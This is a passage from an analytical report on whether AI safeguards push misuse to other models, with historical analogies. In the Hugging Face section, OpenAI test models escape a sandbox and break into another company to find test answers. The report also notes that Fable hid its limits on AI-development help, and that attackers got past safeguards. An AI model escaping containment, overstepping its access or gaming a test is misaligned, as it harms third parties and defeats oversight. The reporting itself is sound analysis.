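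OpenAI then proposed going further. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on successive thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that OpenAI argues the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

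OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea on 22 November and published OpenAI's figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies are difficult to compare this way, because models read text in pieces called tokens and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error, or loss, of 90 units. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem.

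Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

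Z.ai says GLM-5.3's gain in hacking skill came entirely from post-training. If so, the base model's loss would not have changed, and a limit on loss alone would have missed the gain. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with other measurements. To prevent misuse, those would need to include a direct test of hacking and biological skills.

Kaplan's reply is the clearest case so far of one AI company following another's example. Pachocki disclosed figures that AI companies rarely share, and twelve days later Kaplan did the same, citing Pachocki's example as the reason. But the companies only matched each other's disclosures, and neither has yet agreed to stop at any particular point. Anthropic was already moving in this direction. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposals for laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies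 and set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Both companies might want shared rules because they fear the technology, or because such rules would also slow their competitors.

### China's choice about open weights

The Chinese government could do more than any of these companies to limit the spread of models that nobody monitors. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, so it must have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. The government does not seem to have settled on a policy. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for AI to be secure and controllable.

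China benefits from releasing open models. Foreign companies that build on them may think better of China and buy Chinese cloud services, and cheap open models undercut expensive American ones. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. By keeping their best models closed, American developers leave more of this market to Chinese companies. This comes close to a rival exploiting restraint, although American companies also have commercial reasons to keep their weights closed.

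Webster adds that Chinese start-ups don't have enough chips to both serve all their users and train new models. Publishing a model's weights lets other people supply the hardware to run it. American chip controls may have made Chinese developers more willing to release models that no one can monitor or recall. If so, that restriction has made some malicious use easier. Nobody has measured how much the chip shortage contributes to these releases, and start-ups with enough chips would still want the attention and investment that DeepSeek won by publishing its model. The shortage also slows the training of new models.

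Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, because the state already monitors internet use closely and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks Beijing is more likely to restrict them if AI hacking threatens Chinese interests. When he wrote in August, American and British testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, but its developer, Moonshot, has since closed most of that gap. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that China might make "the same calculation as the US" and find such models too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026).

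If China restricts open releases, its officials may have decided to do so based on their own tests, regardless of what American companies did. American restraint would deserve more credit if the restriction came out of talks between the two governments, because each side could offer its own limits in exchange for the other's. Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in September.

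Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once models with similar capabilities are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep those capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. A Chinese restriction would weaken that objection for future models, but neither government can recall the weights that Chinese companies have already published.

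## Whether attackers and defenders move to other models

Stoica's objection depends on people finding a free substitute when American developers turn them away. Some of the people described in AI companies' threat reports on the misuse they have caught found a substitute. Others kept returning to ChatGPT or Claude even though they could have used an unmonitored model.

### Which models attackers use

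Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a spy whose methods and targets pointed to the Russian state. The spy used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. An intelligence service can afford the hardware to run an open-weight model privately, and Anthropic would never have seen the work if the spy had used one.

The hackers in that report used only Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. An attacker who can't get help from a company's newest model can fall back on its older ones. The older models have weaker safeguards, but they are less capable, and the company still monitors their use.

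OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the users had to hide their location, although they could have downloaded good Chinese models for free. OpenAI calls their choice of ChatGPT ironic and says it cannot tell why they made it. Perhaps they thought ChatGPT wrote more natural English, or were used to it. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying but helped with much of the rest.

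Other attackers combine several models. OpenAI saw more of this during 2025, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that these attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with another tool. A Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI had already disrupted returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing tools that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also found that it and Anthropic had caught the same attacker. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices.

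Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble.ai sells deepfake detection, told IT Brew (2025) that offenders switch models when they are banned. Some probably do, but using two models side by side is not evidence of it, because someone may always have planned with ChatGPT and made videos elsewhere. To show displacement, an investigator would have to find the same person doing more with another model after a ban than before it. The campaign against Takaichi comes close to showing this, because it went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the user's colleagues may already have been using Chinese models.

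Developers see mainly their own users, so their reports can show that some attackers stay, but not what share move to other models. Suppose OpenAI bans 100 scammers, of whom 30 open new accounts, 30 give up and 40 download an open-weight model. OpenAI can catch only the 30 who return, and it would see the same thing if the other 70 had all given up.

Google can see beyond activity involving its own Gemini models because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both sources and describes attackers as moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. But even a victim with good records may be unable to identify the attacker's model. The AI company Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder in July 2026 but didn't know which model was behind them.

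### What attackers lose

A banned attacker can sometimes keep using the same model through somebody else's account. Anthropic found that hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole victims' access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning known criminals doesn't help much here because the account belongs to a real customer, so the developer has to notice what the user is doing with it.

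When attackers do switch models, what they lose depends on how much the original model was helping. For propaganda, that may be very little. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a single prompt that produced seven short posts for a Russian network, six of which appeared on X. The most-viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI therefore thinks the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI. Almost any model could have written those posts, so a refusal would have hindered the network little, but ChatGPT wasn't adding much harm either.

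Romance scammers in Cambodia depended on ChatGPT more heavily. They used it to charm Indonesian men, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim. Judging by their own figures, which OpenAI could not verify, they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. An open-weight model could do the same work, but the gang had built a chatbot on OpenAI's service and would have had to rebuild it. If the gang took $3,000 a day and needed ten days to recover, a ban would save its victims $30,000 even if the substitute was just as good.

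Hackers have more to lose by switching, because AI contributes more to their work and open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Even so, they can do serious damage with a recent substitute. In Epoch AI's October experiment, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which an extortion gang could easily afford. Researchers ran that experiment, and a less skilled criminal might have less success. The experiment also did not measure how many attackers have switched, only what they could achieve if they did.

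Moving to an open-weight model doesn't always mean escaping supervision. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, and that hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to small specialist firms. A host can choose to monitor for abuse and close accounts. Only users who run the model on their own hardware have no host that could monitor them. But the think tank also cites tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese open models much more easily than those of American models, so an attacker who gives up some capability by switching may face weaker restrictions.

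### Sexual deepfakes

Making a fake sexual picture of a real person takes far less skill than hacking, and specialised "nudify" apps have offered this for years. If people simply went to those apps when a mainstream chatbot refused, a chatbot that stopped refusing would add little harm. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to being such a chatbot. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them look nearly undressed, and that it posted the results publicly.

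The pictures spread so widely that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the British regulator opened an investigation. On 9 January X limited image editing on its site to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from making such edits of real people. Many of the users had presumably never looked for a nudify app, and did this because it took one short message on a site they were already using. This suggests refusals by mainstream services stop many casual offenders. The evidence is weak, though, because publicity drew people in, and nobody outside xAI can tell how many users had made such pictures before or went elsewhere afterwards.

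Committed offenders sometimes go to the trouble of getting into a closed model even when open-weight ones are available. In a lawsuit made public in 2025, Microsoft accused an international group of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others. Buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things, although open-weight image models were available at the time.

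So the share of blocked users who switch, s, probably varies widely by type of harm. It may be low where most offenders act on impulse, and higher for professional crime. The professionals in these reports are persistent, but they spend much of their effort trying to regain access to the models they were banned from.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Critics also say that refusals deprive defenders of useful tools. Their best example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an intruder broke in through its dataset-processing system, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal networks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent ran the whole operation. The company's AI-assisted monitoring helped catch it.

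The company's staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. Reading more than 17,000 log entries by hand would have taken days, so they turned to leading models available through commercial services. The analysis meant sending those models large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and they treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one.

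Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai had released the month before, ran a compressed version on its own machines, and finished in hours. The switch also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready to run in-house before they need one. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

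David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a stronger conclusion, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models had let his staff work without asking anyone's permission. His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the breach.

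On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker had been its own models. The company had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype could hack, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models escaped from the closed test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's announcement changed what the case can prove, because it showed that the attacker's models came from OpenAI itself, which had removed their safeguards. Until then, it looked as though the attacker might have used an unrestricted open-weight model while the victim struggled with a restricted one. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, safeguards like those that hindered the defenders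 would also have caught the attack.

The refusals still hindered Hugging Face, and an attacker with an open-weight model could have put it in the same position. In the first section's formula, this harm belongs in L, the harm from weaker defences. L seems to have been small here, because Hugging Face found a substitute and finished quickly. The case makes it harder to argue both that good substitutes make restrictions pointless and that restrictions leave defenders helpless. But Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to run an open-weight model, and a hospital with two IT staff might not have been able to do the same.

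### Whether vetted access is enough

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security teams. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, recommended this approach for developers in general. He said in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, that they should keep their safeguards but replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation".

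Vetting users addresses the fault that Hugging Face complained about. According to the same story, attackers have tricked models into helping them by pretending to do defensive work, and requests from attackers and defenders can look identical. A filter based only on the request must therefore block some defenders or let some attackers through. A filter that also uses the user's identity can allow a request from a vetted defender and block the same request from someone else.

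Access may come too late to help during an attack. OpenAI announced the access after Hugging Face had contained the breach and begun its reconstruction. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, wrote that the intrusion lasted about four days. If approval took a week, a victim who applied on the first day would get an answer three days after the intruder had gone. Lee advises testing an open-weight model in advance instead of relying on an exception process as a fallback. An industry post-mortem that he helped to write makes the same recommendation.

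Organisations could apply before anything goes wrong, and large ones with security teams probably will. Many smaller ones won't think of it until they are under attack. Developers could approve emergency response firms, which serve hundreds of clients, so that victims could hire one that is already approved. They could also run an emergency channel at all hours. Even with both measures, a victim may still prefer a private model to avoid sending stolen passwords to an outside company.

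Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that safety rules put defenders at a disadvantage if they restrict legitimate work while attackers can still get capable models. He expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve. His argument is strongest against blanket refusals. It would apply less to a scheme that approved most serious defenders in advance, because only the defenders it missed would be restricted. Those defenders could also use open-weight models, so the ones who lose most are those with neither approval nor the means to run a model themselves.

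Vetted access also lasts only as long as the developer and its government allow. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June 2026 after weeks of negotiation, and that the American export order took it away days later.

### The June suspension as an experiment

That order, issued on 12 June, also took Fable 5 away from ordinary customers, so it offers a rough test of where people go when a careful developer's model becomes unavailable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government's concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the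 same without any bypass.

Fable became available again on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the order. Economists would call the suspension a natural experiment because it suddenly changed people's options for reasons unrelated to their own choices. If restrictions drive customers to less careful developers, Anthropic's share of use should have fallen during the suspension.

Some evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch easily between hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's data to estimate how many of the tokens customers sent in June went to each company's models.

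| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change from first week to last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −6.8 |

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, in the second of these weeks. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points afterwards, most of which went to Z.ai's GLM models.

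The figures don't support such a definite conclusion. The 3.1-point drop is measured from the week of Fable's launch, when many people were trying it out. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points. Its traffic rose over that period from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole marketplace grew. DeepSeek lost 6.8 points over the same four weeks and Google lost 3.2, although nobody had suspended their models.

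Z.ai's rise is also a little smaller than it looks, because the zeros seem to leave out its older model, GLM-5.1, which was handling about 63 billion tokens a day. Z.ai's share of traffic still grew a lot in two weeks, from about 1.3% in the week of Fable's launch to about 7% at the end of June, according to the daily figures in the same analysis.

But Z.ai had just released a much better model. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic cut off Fable. *Quantitative Analysis* dates the announcement to 16 June, but on either date the launch and the suspension overlap almost completely. A strong, cheap new model would have attracted customers even without the suspension. But Z.ai's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while advertising his model's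 openness, so the suspension may have made the launch more successful. The weekly shares can't separate the two effects.

The suspension was also mild for most customers. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8 without switching to another provider.

*Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers were already angry because Fable limited help with developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within about two days. Customers who left in mid-June could have been reacting to the hidden limits, the government's order or Z.ai's price. OpenRouter could learn more by comparing customers who had used Fable before 12 June with similar customers who had used only Opus. If the suspension drove people to Z.ai, the Fable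 users should have moved at a higher rate.

### A shift that was already under way

Chinese models had been gaining share on OpenRouter long before the order. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* cites a study co-written by OpenRouter, in which the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% during 2025. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, puts all Chinese models at 61% of tokens by late February. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, says they passed American models in early March. The two accounts differ on when Chinese models took the lead, but both put it at least three months before Fable existed.

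By mid-July, two weeks after Fable's return, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributes this mainly to price, since most office work doesn't need the most capable model and the alternatives can cost up to 50 times less. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese models handled 63% of American companies' tokens in early July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

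OpenRouter's rankings show that its customers switch models quickly. In mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, an American closed model, first with 17.4 trillion tokens, ahead of Tencent's Hy4 preview with 13.6 trillion. In the week beginning 2 November, DeepSeek received 31.8% of requests, OpenAI 19.3%, Z.ai 7.4% and Anthropic 5.8%. Requests to Z.ai had fallen by 38% in one week. By comparison, Anthropic's token traffic fell by about 5% between the week of Fable's launch and the end of June.

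These rankings cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out people who use Claude or ChatGPT directly. They also measure tokens rather than spending. A commentary in Fortune (2026) put Anthropic at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. On those figures, customers pay about seven times as much per token for Claude as for other models. A company can therefore lose most of the cheap work and still earn enough to stay among the leaders, which is relevant to the fear that careful developers will run out of money.

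Most of these customers are writing software or summarising documents, so their move to Chinese models does not in itself increase malicious use, but it could do so indirectly. Chinese developers gain reputation and some revenue, which may help them build more capable models with weaker safeguards. Businesses that switch may also become easier targets, because Chinese models were easier for outsiders to hijack in tests that the Manhattan Institute cites. But if low prices are the main attraction, American developers would not win many of these customers back by removing safeguards.

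## What happened when restraint was tried in other fields

AI companies have restricted powerful models for only a few years, and outsiders see little of the effects. Scientists, governments and police forces have held things back for much longer, so historians and economists have had time to work out how others responded.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, wanted to keep the details from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France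 and Denmark would share the results privately.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" to the proposal to delay publication. He then agreed to hold back his own papers, and two prominent British physicists promised their support. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A mistaken news report had also led them to think that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research.

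Szilard's second attempt went better. In the spring of 1940 he and his allies held back two important American findings. One was Fermi's measurement that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. The other was a paper predicting that reactors could make the element now called plutonium. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him all papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided which to print. One revealing paper had already been published because the Berkeley team that wrote it hadn't seen its relevance to bombs.

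German scientists measured carbon later that year, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may overstate the effect of secrecy. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German officials knew purer carbon might work but preferred heavy water because it looked cheaper. On either account, withholding the figure didn't help Germany.

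Physicists' silence about their nuclear research may have helped the Soviet Union. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. If Stalin acted on that letter, the silence helped start a Soviet project by revealing the American one.

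But the letter may have made no difference. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb points out that Soviet spies had also sent home a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942, after receiving intelligence about German work.

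Soviet physicists didn't need the hint. Flerov and his colleagues had proposed research on a chain reaction in 1940. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov's letter, V.A. Maslov urged the government to organise work on military uses of atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Two other physicists used a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to calculate that a bomb might need only ten kilograms of uranium. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the method.

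So the Soviet Union learned more from what physicists published than from what they withheld. Its project also stayed small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima, after which Stalin made it a crash programme. In May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for about 400 more people for their main laboratory, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme.

Flerov became suspicious of the silence because physicists had previously published almost everything. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a rival would learn little from one more missing paper. The physicists also had an advantage AI developers lack, because very few laboratories could do the crucial experiments in 1939 and most of them were on the same side, but their first plan still failed because of a single refusal.

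### The weapons the United States gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks and in April 1972 signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed, and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people.

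The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Its leaders approved the great expansion at the end of 1971, two years after Nixon's announcement but before anyone had signed the convention. This looks like what people who hold the displacement view fear, with the careful side disarming while the ruthless side presses ahead. But to blame American restraint, one would have to show that Soviet leaders would have decided differently if the American programme had continued.

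The Soviet government has never released its records of the decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs it mainly from interviews with scientists who worked in the programme. He gives a leading part to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind after the state had spent decades backing the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressing genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon, so he presented genetic engineering to the party as a weapon. The armed forces were receptive because they habitually copied American technology and expected the Americans to be doing the same work.

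Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the existing programme, a civilian industry that could hide a new one, and the good chance of keeping it secret. He doesn't list a belief that American withdrawal had created an opportunity. The programme's supporters argued that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories the same thing, and said the Soviet Union had to develop them too. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas says senior intelligence officials probably knew the American programme had ended but may not have told their subordinates.

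American agencies had made the suspicion worse. The FBI and the US Army had been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 they sent messages claiming that a secret American programme continued. Other parts of the government found out and stopped this by mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Party documents available to him never mention the messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

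Leitenberg and Zilinskas's joint history seems to give the messages a larger role. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to the book, false stories may have fuelled the Soviet work, and officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so. Both accounts could be right if the false stories increased production of an existing weapon but did not determine the larger decision.

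If Soviet leaders acted because they thought the Americans were cheating, a real American programme would have given them the same reason to act, with better evidence. It would also have given them more to copy. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published details of its bomblets. Nixon's decision may even have helped the officials in Moscow who considered biological weapons useless, though they lost the argument.

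American restraint did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but there is little sign that it caused the programme either. The most important weakness was the lack of inspections in the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain's draft had provided for them, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them. Western governments got their first account from inside the programme when a laboratory director defected in 1989.

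An AI developer could train a dangerous model in secret too, although a large data centre is easier to find than a fermenter. The bigger difference is in what the developer would have to give up. The United States gave up biological weapons that it considered to have little military use and kept its nuclear arsenal, whereas a company that stops developing its best models gives up the product that brings in its revenue.

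### Encryption and the foreign competition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could read the messages of foreign states and criminals. Companies could readily export ordinary software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the 56-bit key of the American standard cipher has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers.

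Foreign buyers could get strong encryption from outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The same researchers had counted 656 products in December 1997, so the total grew by 23% in about eighteen months.

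The American software industry used such counts to argue that the controls only shifted business to foreign companies. The controls probably did help some of those companies, which could advertise stronger protection than American rivals were allowed to sell. But a count of products doesn't show how many people used them, and many would have existed anyway because researchers had already published good ciphers. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) repeated the count sixteen years after the US government lifted most of the controls. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, so foreign developers evidently didn't need American restrictions to stay in business.

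In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the controls had helped to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, though it recommended relaxing them step by step. Much of the delay came from inconvenience. A determined criminal could get a foreign program or an illegal copy of an American one, but most people used whatever came with their computer.

Export limits on encryption were meant to help the authorities catch criminals, but they also made it easier for criminals to attack other people, even long after the law changed. Web servers had to support weak "export-grade" ciphers to communicate with software sold abroad, and many continued to do so once the limits were lifted. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and servers into using weak keys left over from the 1990s. About 8% of the million most popular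 websites were initially vulnerable to Logjam. Nobody has shown that criminals exploited these weaknesses on a large scale.

An open-weight model is like a cipher in that anyone can copy it at almost no cost. But one good programmer could write encryption software at home, and nobody can train a leading AI model that way. Encryption is also mainly defensive, so restricting it weakens honest users almost by definition, whereas restricting an AI model that can break into computers weakens attackers as well.

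### Factories and carbon leakage

If one country taxes carbon emissions, some of its factories may lose business to factories in countries that don't, and emissions there may rise. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it by dividing the increase in emissions elsewhere by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and other countries emit 15 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 15%. At 100% the policy doesn't reduce global emissions, and above 100% it increases them.

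Most estimates of carbon leakage come from models of the world economy. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 modeling studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, averaging 14%, when there was no tax on imports to protect domestic industry. The average fell to 6% with such a tax.

A few models produce far higher figures. In *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (2005), Babiker found a leakage rate of 130% when assuming that buyers don't care where a product comes from and that goods become much cheaper to make as factories grow. A modest cost difference can then move a whole industry abroad, where it pollutes more. So displacement alone can make a restriction backfire, but in this model only when all these conditions hold, including the dirtier production abroad.

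Most researchers who looked for leakage from the European Union's carbon market did not find it. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade flows and found no evidence that the scheme had shifted production abroad. This is reassuring about mild policies, but manufacturers had little reason to move in the years studied, because permits were cheap and governments gave many of them away to the industries most exposed to foreign competition.

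Electricity is a harder test, because customers can't tell one power station's output from another's. When several north-eastern US states began charging power stations for their emissions, stations in neighbouring states generated more electricity. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, estimated that this extra generation offset about half of the reduction in emissions.

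The most pessimistic evidence concerns the Kyoto Protocol, under which richer countries agreed to limit their emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that countries with commitments cut their domestic emissions by about 7%. But they found no fall in those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. Taken at face value, this means emissions rose abroad by as much as they fell at home. However, China joined the World Trade Organization while governments were ratifying the protocol, and its exports soon soared for other reasons. Even careful statistics may not fully separate the protocol's effect from that of China's export growth.

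Carbon emissions resemble AI misuse in that their source's location hardly matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, and a fraudster can reach a victim from any country. The competitive pressure is also similar, because careful producers bear costs that their rivals avoid. But a steelmaker needs years and a lot of money to build a plant abroad, while someone who wants a different AI model may be able to switch in an afternoon, so leakage rates for manufacturing probably understate leakage among AI users. They may be a better guide for AI developers, who also need expensive facilities.

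### Whether crime moves around the corner

Criminologists have studied displacement longer than anyone else. If the police watch one street more closely, burglars might go to the next street, choose another time or take up a different crime. For much of the twentieth century, many experts assumed that most offenders would adapt in one of these ways, so they saw little point in protecting particular places.

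The evidence was much more encouraging. *Displacement: A review of the empirical literature* (Hesseling, 1994) covered 55 studies. Of these, 22 found no sign of displacement and 33 found some, but none found that all the crime had moved. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and street lighting. The evaluations checked for displacement 574 times and found some in 26% of those checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

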